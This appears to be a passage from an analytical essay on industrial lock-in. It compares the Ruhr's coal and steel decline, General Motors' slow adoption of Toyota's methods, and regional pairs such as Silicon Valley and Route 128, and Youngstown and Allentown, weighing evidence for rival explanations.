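Writers sometimes name Ford among the companies turned away, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Ford did build a large factory in Cologne. According to KuLaDig's *Fordwerke (Tor 1) in Niehl*, an entry in a German heritage database, Ford wanted a site on a waterway close to an important market. Cologne was near the Ruhr, and its mayor, Konrad Adenauer, offered land directly on the Rhine. Work began in September 1930, and the first car left the factory in May 1931. Ford had ordinary reasons for choosing Cologne, and it chose nearly thirty years before the coal crisis, so the decision isn't evidence of how coal companies behaved once their own industry was in decline. Ford may have been refused land later, but the case for a land lockout doesn't depend on it. The lockout also had exceptions, since another carmaker, Opel, opened a factory in Bochum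 in the 1960s.

### From preserving the old industries to looking ahead

Dahlbeck and colleagues sort the region's policies into three types. Preserving policy tries to prevent or delay an industry's contraction. Reactive policy accepts the contraction and softens its effects on people, for example through early retirement. Forward-looking policy tries to build up other activities before the old ones have gone. The table applies these types to the four periods in Dahlbeck and colleagues' history of the region.

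| Period | Main measures | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–1974 | Coal subsidies, new roads, the first universities | Preserving and reactive |
| 1975–1986 | Technology programmes, mostly for coal, energy and steel | Preserving and reactive |
| 1987–1999 | Regional conferences, renewal of the Emscher valley | Mostly preserving and reactive, with some new approaches |
| From 2000 | Support for selected fields such as health care and logistics | Reactive, with some forward-looking projects |

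Governments spent much of their modernisation money on existing industries. From 1974 to 1984 the state's technology programme for mining provided 620 million marks, and a programme for steel added about 500 million between 1979 and 1989. The programme for small and medium-sized firms in all sectors received 350 million. But the state also helped the region to change by deciding in 1961 to found a university in the Ruhr, which had none. Lectures began at Bochum in 1965. Dahlbeck and colleagues classify such investments as reactive, because other parts of Germany had made them sooner, but credit them with lasting benefits.

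From 1987 the state asked local councils, firms and unions to draw up plans for six parts of the Ruhr, instead of looking for one solution for the whole region. In 1989 it began the International Building Exhibition Emscher Park, a ten-year programme for the northern Ruhr. Its 129 projects cost about 4.6 billion marks. They turned disused industrial buildings into museums, offices and homes, and started to restore the Emscher, a river that carried untreated sewage. The programme improved the region's appearance and reputation but created few jobs.

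Dahlbeck and colleagues write that the Ruhr began to move towards a more varied economy in the late 1980s, but their assessments of individual programmes suggest that the change came later and was less complete. They describe the regional plans of 1987 as still preserving and reactive in effect, and note that even after 2000, a programme to support resource efficiency included hard coal mining. New industries, including environmental technology, grew slowly.

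### Was the Ruhr locked in?

A claim of lock-in requires, first, a sign of change that people could have seen at the time. Coal producers had a very clear one. Sales for heating fell by almost 40 million tons between 1957 and 1970, more than the total fall in output, and a household that had bought an oil boiler was unlikely to go back. Steelmakers had less warning. They bought nearly as much German coal in 1970 as in 1957, and the oil shock of 1973 made it hard to tell a world recession from a permanent loss of markets.

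People in the Ruhr went along with shrinking the old industry but resisted most when asked to make room for something else. The number of mines fell from 173 to 69 in thirteen years, and from 1963 the federal government paid premiums for closures. Writers often cite the sixty years it took to close the mines as evidence of lock-in, but that evidence is therefore weak. The empty sites and the suppliers with only one customer are much stronger evidence.

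Grabher's account of the causes is convincing but incomplete. It connects the delay to particular firms and politicians, as a claim of lock-in should, through the land lockout and the coal group in parliament. But some important decisions came from outside the Ruhr. The federal government supported coal partly because it wanted a domestic source of energy during the Cold War, and it forced the 1969 merger by threatening to withdraw all benefits from companies that stayed out. In 1975 the state took planning away from the Ruhr's own association and divided it among three administrative districts that extended beyond the region, which made a common plan harder. Bross and Walter add that large companies began to diversify in the late 1970s, though mostly outside the Ruhr, so they were able to leave the old path even when their home region could not.

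The remaining test is whether comparable people elsewhere did better. A later section covers other regions, but we can also compare the north and south of the Ruhr. Mining declined first in the south, from the late 1950s, and moved north. Both areas had the same state government and unions, but the south is now much better off, while the north has high long-term unemployment and more poverty. This fits the idea that keeping the mines open longer made the eventual change harder. It doesn't prove it, because the south also gained universities in the 1960s and several technology centres later, and Gärtner gives these much of the credit.

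The share of the Ruhr's workers in mining, manufacturing and construction eventually fell to the national level. In 1950 it was 63 percent, against 43 percent in West Germany. In 1990 it was 44 percent, about what West Germany's had been ten years earlier, and by 2000 it was 33 percent in both the Ruhr and Germany as a whole. Between 1970 and 1990 the Ruhr lost about 322,000 industrial jobs and gained about 300,000 in services. But most of the new jobs paid far less than mining, and the Ruhr's unemployment rate in 2000 was still 12.2 percent, against 8.1 percent in Germany as a whole.

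### Cheap imports and the choice to go slowly

Competition from cheaper fuel is a rival explanation for the Ruhr's decline, and for coal it is largely right. Output per man and shift underground rose from about 1.6 tons in 1957 to 7.3 tons in 2015, but German coal still couldn't compete with imports. Lock-in is an explanation for why so few other industries had grown up by the time mining ended, rather than for why mining ended. Cheap American coal doesn't explain why a steel company refused to sell a field.

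The other rival reading is that the region did change slowly, but that this was not a failure. Goch argues that the ability of firms, unions and governments to cooperate was the most important reason for the Ruhr's success in restructuring. Young miners moved to pits that were still open and older ones retired early, some at fifty, so nobody in the core workforce of mining and steel ended up "on the street". Gärtner adds that the miners' pensions supported local shops and services. DGB NRW's *Thesenpapier Ruhrgebiet*, a position paper from the state's trade union federation, argues that the Ruhr could not have reached even its present state without massive government intervention. The federation has an interest in that conclusion, since its member unions helped negotiate the policy. But Dahlbeck and colleagues, who are more critical, also find that the Ruhr avoided the upheaval that followed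 pit closures in Britain.

Many employees of the supply firms received little or no severance pay, because the special rules for coal and steel did not cover them. Their employers were also the least able to find new business when orders stopped, because functional lock-in had left those firms without other customers. Electricity consumers and taxpayers paid the remaining costs. Gärtner declines to judge whether the total cost was too high, but criticises the long concentration on large companies.

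Goch's "cooperation" and Grabher's "political lock-in" refer to largely the same alliance of people. The alliance gave miners time and money to leave their trade, which was expensive but defensible. It also protected the large companies from competitors for land and workers, which the miners' security did not require. The state that pensioned off miners at fifty could also have pressed their former employers to sell colliery sites in 1965, which might have given the miners' children somewhere else to work.

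## Detroit: shared assumptions and Japanese competition

General Motors (GM), Ford and Chrysler, the three big carmakers of the Detroit area, held 92 percent of the American car market in 1965, according to *Explaining the Relative Competitive Decline of America’s Automotive Industry* (2026), a report from the think tank ITIF. Klier's *From tail fins to hybrids* (2009) finds that their combined share fell by more than 40 percentage points between the mid-1950s and 2008. GM's own share fell from 46 percent in 1980 to 20 percent in 2009, the year it went bankrupt, according to Helper and Henderson's *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* (2014). Writers on lock-in usually treat Detroit's decline as a case of cognitive lock-in. The executives lived and worked near each other, shared a once-accurate picture of the business, and for years misread what Japanese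 firms were doing.

The decline of these firms and the decline of the city were separate events. EIG's *Myths and Lessons from a Century of American Automaking* (2025) reports just over 220,000 car workers in the city of Detroit in 1950 and fewer than 100,000 in 1970. Many of the lost jobs had moved to other parts of Michigan. Mistaken beliefs about Japanese cars may explain GM's decline, but they can't explain why Detroit's factories were already losing workers, since imports of all kinds held only 5 percent of the American market in 1962.

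### What the executives believed

Critics say Detroit's executives in the 1970s believed that American buyers wanted large cars, that better quality cost more, that workers needed close supervision, and that the only rivals that mattered were the other two Detroit automakers.

The belief about workers has the best evidence, because GM organised its factories around it. A worker on a GM assembly line might screw in the same few bolts every sixty seconds for eight to ten hours. Supervisors and engineers decided how to improve the work, and inspectors checked the cars at the end. In *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (Adler, 1992), a worker recalls that on his first day at GM, the personnel manager told the new employees that the company had hired them the way it ordered sandpaper, and would put them back on the street when it no longer needed them.

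Factory layouts also fit the belief about quality. Womack, Jones and Roos (1990), in *The Machine That Changed the World*, report on a five-year Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study of the world's car industry. They write that mass producers aimed for "good enough", meaning an acceptable number of defects, and argued that doing better would cost too much. At GM's plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, they found an enormous area at the end of the line full of finished cars that needed repairs. Only senior managers could stop the line for any reason other than safety, so workers let faulty cars go by.

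The evidence for what executives believed about customers and rivals is mostly their own statements. According to Helper and Henderson, GM's senior managers throughout the 1970s attributed Japanese success to low wages and poor working conditions, and insisted that their own small cars were competitive while the trade press ridiculed those cars. They dismissed Japanese sales as a quirk of buyers on the East and West coasts, and rejected figures on Toyota's productivity as wrong or misleading. Helper and Henderson partly connect these views with the industry's concentration in Detroit. AME, a manufacturers' association, reports that imports had half of the California market by 1982, but an executive driving to work in Michigan probably saw few of them.

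Much of this evidence comes from journalists' books, and a car executive would defend his small cars in public whatever he thought of them. Helper and Henderson can't tell how much GM's managers misjudged the threat and how much they had too little reason to act on it. They also allow that the denial may have been rational, since many threats come to nothing and large changes are expensive. Detroit had fought off a wave of small imports in the 1950s, according to The New Republic's *Chart Of The Day*, so executives who remembered it had some reason to expect the same again.

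In 1922 GM tried to introduce a copper-cooled engine and failed, mainly because senior managers had forced it on the Chevrolet division. Alfred Sloan, who later ran GM, concluded that the company didn't need to lead in design or risk untried experiments. GM engineers were still citing the episode in 1987 as a reason to avoid technical risks. Because they were explaining decisions inside the company rather than defending it to reporters, their remarks are better evidence of a shared belief than most of the public statements.

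### Hours and defects per car

In 1986 the MIT researchers began to measure how much the firms differed in labor hours per car and in defects. They divided the hours worked by everyone at a plant, including managers and support staff, by the number of cars it built. To make the plants comparable, they counted only a standard set of tasks, left out absent workers, and adjusted for the size of the car and its optional equipment. They took defects from a survey of American buyers who had owned their cars for three months, and counted only faults that the assembly plant could have caused, such as poor paint or water leaks.

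| | GM Framingham | Toyota Takaoka (Japan) |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per car, unadjusted | 40.7 | 18.0 |
| Hours per car, adjusted | 31 | 16 |
| Assembly defects per 100 cars | 130 | 45 |
| Stock of parts | 2 weeks | 2 hours |

These figures exaggerate the general gap, because Framingham was the worst American-owned plant in North America. In the larger survey of 1989, American-owned plants in North America averaged 24.9 hours, 48 percent more than the 16.8 hours averaged by Japanese plants in Japan. The American plants also had about 50 percent more defects. Individual plants varied widely, and the slowest Japanese plant, at 25.9 hours, was slightly slower than the American average.

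The survey also tested the belief that quality costs money. If it did, the plants with the fewest defects should have needed the most labor hours. Womack and colleagues found almost no relationship between defects and hours across the world's plants, with a correlation of 0.15. Some plants were both quick and accurate, so a company with many defects wasn't necessarily saving money by accepting them.

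Critics objected that some cars are easier to assemble than others. MacDuffie and Pil, who continued the survey, concede in *The International Assembly Plant study* (2012) that they had no good measure of ease of assembly for final assembly. They call the measure in the 1990 book, which relied on a few people's opinions of each company, "hardly valid". They reply that the gaps between regions would remain large even with errors of 10 to 20 percent that favoured one region. That is true for errors of 10 percent, but if the American hours were 20 percent too high and the Japanese hours 20 percent too low, the two averages would be about equal.

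European-owned plants in Europe did much worse than either, at 35.3 hours. Their managers had never worked in Detroit, so their poor results count against any explanation that depends on the city.

### NUMMI: the same workers under Toyota

GM closed its plant in Fremont, California, in 1982 and reopened it with Toyota in 1984 as New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI). GM wanted to learn Toyota's methods and to have a good small car to sell, while Toyota wanted experience with American unions and suppliers. Toyota designed the car and ran the factory. It hired about 2,200 hourly workers over twenty months, some 85 percent of them from the old plant, including the entire union leadership. Adler gives figures for the plant before and after it reopened.

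| | GM-Fremont | NUMMI |
|---|---|---|
| Absenteeism | 20–25% | 2.5% (average of first four years) |
| Grievances | over 700 unresolved at closure | about 30 filed in four years |
| Hours per car, unadjusted | 43.1 | 20.8 |
| Hours per car, adjusted | 29.1 | 19.6 |
| *Consumer Reports* reliability index | 2.6–3.0 | 3.6–3.8 |

The hours are for 1978 and 1986. Adler's table gives Fremont's adjusted total as 48.5, but the hourly and salaried figures above it add up to 29.1. The adjustment reduces the fall in hours from a half to a third. The old plant has no defect count comparable to the MIT figures, but NUMMI's cars had 45 assembly defects per 100, the same as Takaoka's.

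Toyota achieved this while prescribing workers' movements more exactly than GM had, and everyone Adler spoke to agreed that they worked harder. But small teams of workers wrote and revised the instructions themselves, whereas the old plant had employed 82 industrial engineers to set methods. Any worker could pull a cord to call for help and, if necessary, stop the line. Toyota also promised to avoid layoffs. When sales were poor in 1987 and 1988, it kept its surplus workers and gave them training or other jobs in the plant.

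NUMMI was close to an experiment, but several other things changed along with the management.

- *The workers had been unemployed.* At the end of 1983, 40 percent of those who had lost their jobs at Fremont still had no work. One NUMMI worker told Adler that he thought about the plant closing every day he came in. George Nano, who led the union's bargaining committee, replied that plenty of other plants had laid people off without any such improvement.
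- *Toyota chose whom to hire.* Applicants took three days of tests. But the tests eliminated only about 800 of the 3,200 people who applied, and the union disputed just four decisions.
- *The car was different.* NUMMI built a version of the Toyota Corolla. When eight carmakers ranked their competitors' products for ease of assembly, Toyota came first and GM tenth. *Point/Counterpoint*, an exchange about NUMMI and a Volvo plant in Sweden, adds that better parts also saved NUMMI time.

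The car's design could explain a good part of the fall in hours, but it is much less likely to explain why people started coming to work or stopped filing grievances. The results also lasted, with absenteeism still at 3 percent in 1991. However much of the improvement came from Toyota's methods, GM could no longer say that American union members were incapable of building good cars.

NUMMI still hadn't broken even in 1991, because GM's version of the car sold badly. Helper and Henderson report that buyers paid over 20 percent more for a nearly identical car from the same line if it had a Toyota badge. GM had lost its reputation for quality, and building a good car did not immediately restore it.

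### Why General Motors was slow to copy

GM took more than twenty years to adopt Toyota's methods consistently, even though it had plenty of money. Between 1980 and 1985 it spent over $45 billion on acquisitions and automation, more than the combined stock market value of Toyota and Honda.

When the MIT researchers came to Framingham in 1986, several senior managers there had just toured NUMMI. One was sure that it had secret repair areas and secret stocks of parts, because he hadn't seen enough of either for a "real" plant. Another said, "They build cars just like we do." These remarks are strong evidence of cognitive lock-in, because even after touring NUMMI, the managers explained it by the rules of their own plant.

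Other managers accepted that Toyota was ahead but thought its advantage lay in the equipment. A GM vice president ordered one manager to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and make his own plant look the same. Copying the equipment couldn't work without trust between managers and workers. At NUMMI, workers could pull a cord above the assembly line to stop it when they found a fault. Stopping the line for a popular model could cost $10,000 a minute in lost profit, and nobody could list in advance every fault that justified it. The manager had to trust workers not to pull the cord for a rest, and the workers had to trust the manager not to punish them for pulling it. Helper and Henderson call this kind of understanding a relational contract, which is too vague for a court to enforce but which both sides keep because they want to go on dealing with each other. When GM installed the cords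 in some factories, workers who pulled them got yelled at.

GM's history made such trust hard to build. In 1984 the company proposed teamwork to the union, and then a leaked memo suggested that it planned to use the new contract to cut jobs. In 1990 managers at a parts plant in Trenton, New Jersey, asked workers for suggestions and received many, but nobody was assigned to answer them, and the workers soon gave up. In 1991 GM's North American operations lost nearly $5 billion, which convinced most of the company that it had to change. It responded by announcing 21 plant closures and 74,000 job cuts, which lost it much of the goodwill it needed to change.

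Plant managers could also ignore the new methods without risk. One asked a colleague who had come to explain NUMMI to leave his factory. When a reporter asked why the chief executive didn't fire such people, the colleague answered that GM was a big company and didn't work that way. The methods spread slowly through managers who had worked at NUMMI or at Saturn, GM's other experimental car company, but too late to prevent the bankruptcy.

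Mistaken beliefs therefore explain the 1970s and early 1980s better than they explain the following twenty years. GM's later trouble resembles what management scholars call a core rigidity, a former strength that becomes an obstacle. Central control by experts had made GM the best mass producer in the world, but it left managers with little practice in the cooperation they now needed. Womack and colleagues also contrast GM with Ford, which nearly collapsed in the early 1980s. They argue that companies make only limited progress without such a crisis. If so, Ford's crisis explains why it changed faster than GM, even though the two companies shared a local culture.

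### Suppliers at arm's length

Detroit's suppliers mostly lacked the close, lasting ties to customers that Grabher blamed for much of the Ruhr's rigidity. Susan Helper has surveyed American car suppliers since the 1980s. From the 1950s to the early 1990s, American carmakers usually gave suppliers one-year contracts, bought the same part from as many as six to eight firms, and chose mostly by price. In 1984, GM's suppliers told Helper that they didn't expect the relationship to last, or either side to give help that the contract didn't require. That year, GM asked some of them to move next to its Buick complex in Flint, Michigan, but wouldn't promise them future orders.

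Japanese carmakers had closer ties to their suppliers. Toyota gave a supplier the outer dimensions of a part and the performance it needed, let the supplier design it, and kept buying as long as the supplier met strict targets for cost and defects. Purchased parts made up 70 percent of GM's costs, so relations with suppliers mattered more than wages. Between 1990 and 1996, a sample of American suppliers that sold to both Toyota and an American carmaker cut the defects in their parts by 50 percent for Toyota but only 26 percent for their largest American customer. Since the same suppliers served both, the difference must lie in how they dealt with each customer.

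Dense supplier ties can't explain Detroit's rigidity, then, and Toyota's experience shows that close ties do not always make firms rigid. But in both Detroit and the Ruhr, the large companies designed the parts and sent out drawings, so their suppliers had little reason to employ their own designers. Suppliers learned to follow instructions whether the relationship was friendly or hostile, and that may have mattered more for adaptability than how close the firms were.

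GM had long benefited from keeping its suppliers at a distance. While the Big Three faced little competition, they earned unusually high profits, and a supplier that GM could easily replace could not demand a share. When those profits shrank, GM needed its suppliers' help to improve its cars but had trouble getting it. By 1989 suppliers trusted GM more than they trusted Ford or Chrysler. Then GM's new head of purchasing, Ignacio López, demanded steep price cuts and showed suppliers' confidential designs to their rivals, and by 1993 suppliers no longer trusted GM.

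### Fuel, imports, wages and weak competition

Expensive petrol helped the Japanese firms after the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, because they already made good small cars. But GM's market share kept falling after petrol became cheap again in the mid-1980s. In 2000, GM's cars sold for an average of $3,000 less than Toyotas and Hondas of similar size and equipment, a gap that fuel economy can hardly explain.

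From 1981 Japan restricted its car exports to the United States under American pressure. These limits protected Detroit, so they can't have caused its losses directly. As Autoblog's *This is How Toyota Taught GM How To Build Cars* explains, they raised the price of Japanese cars and encouraged Japanese firms to build them in America instead. The limits probably gave GM a few easier years, but in the longer run they left it competing with Japanese factories in America.

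Labour costs were a burden for GM, which paid as much as $73 an hour, including the pensions and health care of retired workers, while its Japanese competitors paid about $48. In 2005 the obligations to retired workers came to about $1,600 per car. But this was partly a result of GM's decline, because the cost was spread over fewer cars. Henderson and Helper (2016), in *Relational Contracts & the Decline of General Motors*, estimate that with its 1980 market share GM would have paid only about $800 per car. Even the full $1,600 was much less than the $3,000 that buyers took off the price.

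*Labor Market Conflict and the Decline of the Rust Belt* (Alder, Lagakos and Ohanian, 2023) attributes much of the region's decline to conflict between firms and unions. The Rust Belt, defined as eight industrial states from Wisconsin to New York, had 51 percent of American manufacturing jobs in 1950 and 33 percent in 2000. Between 1958 and 1977, its manufacturing industries had a major strike or lockout in 19 percent of years on average, compared with 3 percent in the rest of the country. In the paper's model, firms invest a fixed share of their profits. Strikes and high union wages reduce profits and therefore investment, so productivity grows more slowly and jobs move elsewhere. Labour conflict alone accounts for about half of the 18-point loss in the model, and foreign competition alone for only one point.

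This is a serious rival explanation for the movement of factories out of Detroit, which began long before Japanese cars arrived. It explains much less about why buyers left GM. Honda's factory in Ohio counts as Rust Belt employment, so a customer who switched from a Chevrolet to an Ohio-built Honda would barely affect the figures. Alder and colleagues also adjusted their model to reproduce the observed link between strikes and slow job growth. If shrinking industries had more strikes because they were shrinking, the model would overstate the effect of conflict. And at NUMMI, the same union and many of the same workers almost stopped filing grievances under different managers, so GM's management had partly caused the conflict.

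In a 2014 policy paper, Ohanian had put more weight on weak competition in general, arguing that the region's leading firms had little reason to innovate because nobody threatened them. This explanation is hard to separate from the one about beliefs, because executives who have never faced a serious rival have no need to study one and may lose the ability to recognise one. Weak competition seems to explain how the delay began better than it explains how long it lasted. GM faced strong competition by 1985, but it still took until the 2000s to copy a factory that it half owned.

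There is good evidence that GM's managers misread their position and that they could have taken a better course. It is much harder to show that being in Detroit caused the misreading. European carmakers were even less productive than Detroit's, and Helper and Henderson note that the leaders of American steel and semiconductor firms elsewhere also refused to take their Japanese competitors seriously. Long success alone may produce such beliefs. Having all three carmakers' headquarters in one area probably helped these beliefs last, but nobody has measured by how much.

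### Electric cars and Chinese rivals

The Detroit firms now face another group of foreign competitors with cheaper cars. ITIF's *U.S. Auto Decline Was Driven by Slow Adaptation, Not Just Cheap Labor* (2026) describes the challenge from China as a test similar to the one they failed before. Their recent record on electric cars looks bad. In early 2025, they were postponing new models and shifting from electric cars back to hybrids and petrol, according to Anderson's *Detroit Big 3 Delay Major Models* (2025). GM later took a $6 billion charge for cutting its production of electric cars and batteries, according to Autohaus' *Schlechtes E-Auto-Geschäft*. Ford took charges of about $19.5 billion and stopped making its large electric pickup, the F-150 Lightning.

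Sales have fallen sharply too. GM delivered about 25,500 electric cars in the United States in the third quarter of 2026, down from 66,501 a year earlier, according to *The electric car slows down, GM closes battery factories* (Williams, 2026). The comparison is a little unfair because many buyers hurried to get the $7,500 federal tax credit for electric cars before it ended in September 2025. According to a Reuters investigation cited in Insider Monkey's *Tesla (TSLA), Ford (F), and GM (GM) Face a Weaker EV Market*, the loss of this credit is the main reason for the retreat.

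The old diagnosis, that executives denied anything had changed, fits the early 2020s poorly, because carmakers then spent billions expecting very rapid change. Huxiu's *西方发起第二轮纯电竞争* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, lists what Western carmakers had assumed: fast-growing demand, buyers willing to pay extra, stable government policy and rapidly falling costs. By early 2026 carmakers around the world had written off $55 billion because these things had not all happened. Ford is also responding to its new competitors, whereas GM once ignored Toyota. It is converting a factory in Kentucky to build a smaller electric pickup, the Fathom, which it plans to deliver from autumn 2027 at a base price of $28,350. The Huxiu article also reports that Western carmakers are bringing in Chinese engineers and technology to reduce their costs.

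Firms far from Detroit are also struggling. GM and Ford are both pulling back in China, but BMW, Mercedes and Audi have lost so many buyers there that *BMW, Mercedes And Audi Can't Stop Their Doom Spirals In China* (Kalmowitz, 2026) describes their position as a spiral. Michigan's local culture can't explain the German brands' trouble, just as it can't explain the performance of the European factories in 1989.

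The belief that Americans want large vehicles has held up fairly well. Hindustan Times' *America Has Become the Last Place to Make Money* (2026) reports that foreign carmakers that have lost business to Chinese brands elsewhere are seeking profits in the United States, partly because buyers there still love big vehicles. A company can do well by serving that taste as long as Chinese cars stay out. According to Carscoops' *Detroit’s Big Three Push Back Against Trump’s Chinese Car Invitation* (2026), the Detroit firms opposed President Trump's invitation to Chinese carmakers in September 2026. Their opposition looks more like the beginning of political lock-in than a failure to foresee the competition. The limits on Japanese exports in the 1980s also gave Detroit time to catch up, but GM spent much of that time buying robots, even though the factory it needed to copy was already running in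 Fremont.

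## Comparisons between clusters that adapted and clusters that did not

Researchers studied the Ruhr and Detroit because both had declined, and they found close-knit groups with shared beliefs there. Prosperous regions may have had such groups too. Suppose 80 of a country's 100 industrial regions have close ties between firms, and 20 regions decline for reasons unrelated to those ties. About 16 of those 20 will have close ties. A researcher who visits only the declining regions will find close ties in most of them and may blame the ties for the decline, although they are just as common in the regions that did well.

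Studying only successful regions causes a similar error. Hassink pointed out in 1997 that the popular theories of innovative regions could not distinguish Silicon Valley from the Ruhr. Cumbers complains in work on old industrial regions that research has mostly kept to "all too familiar case studies of regional success".

Comparisons are more useful when the regions were alike when the same change reached them and then fared differently. But researchers have usually picked such pairs because they already knew that one region did well and the other badly. Any two regions also differ in dozens of ways, so a comparison can rule out some explanations but rarely leaves only one.

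### Silicon Valley and Route 128

Route 128 is a highway around Boston. In the 1970s, the companies along it led the world in minicomputers, which were smaller and cheaper than the mainframes of the time. Like Silicon Valley, the area had grown on military spending and university research after the Second World War. *Inside-Out* (Saxenian, 1996) reports that the two regions had roughly the same number of technology jobs in 1975. By 1990, Silicon Valley had added about 150,000, three times as many as Route 128. Both regions had a downturn in the 1980s, but only Silicon Valley recovered quickly.

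Saxenian attributes the difference between Silicon Valley and Route 128 to how firms dealt with each other. Silicon Valley's engineers changed jobs often and exchanged news with people at rival companies, and its firms bought parts from specialists nearby. Route 128's large companies made most things themselves, kept their work secret and expected loyalty.

Her first pair of companies made workstations, powerful desktop computers for engineers. Apollo, on Route 128, pioneered them in 1980, and Sun followed in Silicon Valley two years later. Apollo wrote its own operating system and designed its own processor, so its machines were incompatible with everyone else's. Sun used the existing Unix system, published its specifications and bought nearly all its components, and its workstations sold for half the price. In 1985 Apollo turned down an advanced processor from MIPS, a Silicon Valley firm.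 The next year Apollo committed 30 percent of its research budget to developing its own, which was no faster than the one it could have bought two years earlier. Hewlett-Packard (HP) bought Apollo in 1989.

Saxenian also compares HP with Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), each the largest civilian employer in its region. Both entered the 1980s making minicomputers with proprietary software. The market was moving towards open systems like Sun's and towards RISC processors, which use a simpler set of instructions.

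| 1990 | DEC (Route 128) | HP (Silicon Valley) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from electronics | $13 billion | $13 billion |
| Profit or loss | −$95 million | +$771 million |
| Share of workstation market | 16% | 21% |
| Share of market for RISC systems | none | 31% |
| Share of region's high-technology jobs | almost 20% | 8% |

DEC also had a laboratory in Palo Alto, which developed good RISC and Unix technology in the early 1980s. Headquarters in Massachusetts largely ignored the technology because DEC's existing computers were highly profitable. Tom Furlong, who managed workstation development in both places, told Saxenian that bringing out a new machine took twice as long in the East, where he had to get everything from inside the company. In 1992 DEC moved the work back to headquarters, and Furlong and others left for Silicon Valley firms. This is better evidence of a regional effect than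 the contrast between Apollo and Sun, because the company was the same in both places, but it rests on the recollections of people who preferred California.

Differences in costs, taxes and military spending do not explain why Silicon Valley adapted and Route 128 did not. Land and labor cost more in Silicon Valley, and taxes were about the same. Route 128 depended more on military contracts, but its electronics industry began to decline in 1984, when the value of those contracts was still rising.

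Kenney and von Burg (1999), in *Technology, Entrepreneurship and Path Dependence*, object that Silicon Valley and Route 128 specialised in different products. Silicon Valley made semiconductors, which go into almost everything electronic, so each advance created openings for new firms. Route 128 made minicomputers, which had far fewer uses. On this view, Silicon Valley was lucky that William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, moved to Palo Alto in the 1950s, and that luck mattered much more than its firms' openness.

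Saxenian's *Comment on Kenney and von Burg, ‘Technology, Entrepreneurship and Path Dependence’* (1999) replies that nobody could have known in advance which product was the right one, and that Route 128 had good chip makers of its own. She adds a third example, computer networking equipment. Route 128 had many early firms in the field, including Chipcom and Cabletron, but by the mid-1990s Silicon Valley's Cisco, 3Com and Ascend dominated it. She concedes that Chipcom had deliberately built an open, networked organisation and still missed a major shift in the technology, which weakens her explanation.

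The workstation and networking firms made the same products in both regions, so the product alone can't explain which firms won. But Sun could buy its components only because hundreds of specialist suppliers were nearby, many of them because of semiconductors. Saxenian herself writes that Sun's strategy was inseparable from its location. An equally open company in Massachusetts would have had fewer suppliers nearby, so it is hard to separate Saxenian's explanation, based on openness, from Kenney and von Burg's, based on semiconductors.

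Boston did recover. Saxenian argued in 1999 that if the region's trouble came from how the minicomputer firms were run, its future was open, because people can change how firms are run. Greater Boston has since become one of the world's leading centres of biotechnology, but that industry grew up around the universities and hospitals rather than from reformed computer companies. DEC never recovered, and Compaq bought it in 1998. The rigidity seems to have been confined to one group of firms, which fits Martin and Sunley's objection to treating a region as a single technology.

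### Youngstown and Allentown

Route 128's firms had too few ties with each other, whereas Grabher had blamed the Ruhr's trouble on ties that were too close. Sean Safford's *Why the garden club couldn't save Youngstown*, a 2004 thesis that later became a book, offers a way to reconcile these findings by comparing two steel cities, Youngstown, Ohio, and Allentown, Pennsylvania. In 1975, nearly 35 percent of workers in each city had manufacturing jobs. Both cities lost much of their industry over the next decade, but only Allentown recovered.

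Safford collected the names of the officers and directors of the main companies, banks, universities, churches and clubs in Youngstown and Allentown in 1950 and 1975, according to Shout Youngstown's *why the garden club couldn't save youngstown (part III)* (2006), a post on a local blog. People who served in more than one organisation linked them into a network. In both cities, companies shared many directors with each other, as did civic groups. In Youngstown, the people who ran the companies also ran the civic groups. In Allentown, these were more often different people, and the civic groups brought together leaders from separate parts of the economy.

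A single elite had controlled Youngstown's steel industry since the nineteenth century, while Allentown had two elites, each with its own group of industries, that competed for a hundred years. Colvin (2010), in *Review of the Book Why the Garden Club Couldn’t Save Youngstown*, explains that because Youngstown had only one elite, its leadership fell with the steel industry, and no other organisation could take over. In Allentown, business leaders who knew each other through the Boy Scouts and a citizens' association formed the Lehigh Valley Partnership, which helped to rebuild the economy. Youngstown's most central organisation was the Garden Club, whose members were mostly the wives of local businessmen, so it linked people who already had ties to each other.

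The shorter paper *Why the Garden Club Couldn't Save Youngstown* concludes that dense ties can be a disadvantage in a crisis, and that their density matters less than whether they cross social, political and economic divisions. Safford (2004) reaches a compatible result for Akron and Rochester, New York, in *Searching for Silicon Valley in the Rust Belt*. Rochester's efforts to give local people many occasions to work together did more to produce innovative companies than Akron's approach.

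Colvin finds the argument about Youngstown convincing but has two reservations. First, Safford treats Allentown, about 75 miles from New York and Philadelphia, as similarly placed to Youngstown, which is about as far from Pittsburgh and Cleveland. Colvin objects that few development officials would have agreed in the 1980s, and that all of south-eastern Pennsylvania was reviving at the time. Second, Colvin doubts that the network data could support the argument without Safford's interviews, because if Youngstown had recovered, a historian might have credited its denser ties, such as those formed through the Garden Club.

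People in Allentown also had much longer to prepare for closures than people in Youngstown. Youngstown Sheet and Tube announced the closure of its largest local works in September 1977, and other mills soon followed. Bethlehem Steel went on making steel near Allentown until 1995.

### German textiles, and steel in two countries

Westmünsterland, a textile district on the Dutch border in the same German state as the Ruhr, also lost markets to cheaper foreign producers. *The Strength of Weak Lock-Ins* (Hassink, 2007) examined whether Grabher's account applied there, outside coal and steel, and found that lock-in was weaker and renewal easier. The district had many small and medium-sized family firms instead of a few giants, and some of them moved into specialised products such as technical textiles. No coalition as powerful as the one for coal and steel protected the old business.

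The Ruhr and Westmünsterland had the same state government, so that government can't be the whole reason the Ruhr was slow to adapt. But their industries also differed. A textile firm can replace its looms or move its sewing abroad far more cheaply than a steel company can replace a blast furnace, and textile workers had no special law giving them seats on company boards. Westmünsterland's weak lock-in may therefore be due more to its industry than to the region itself.

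Evenhuis (2016), in *The Political Economy of Adaptation and Resilience in Old Industrial Regions*, instead compared two steel regions in different countries, South Saarland in Germany and Teesside in north-east England. Around 1970, steel employed 14 percent of workers in both, and manufacturing as a whole employed 45 and 47 percent. Evenhuis looked for regions of similar size under different national institutions, which were federal and cooperative in Germany and centralised and more market-driven in Britain. Choosing cases by a suspected cause reduces the problem of choosing them by outcome, though he already knew that Saarland had done better.

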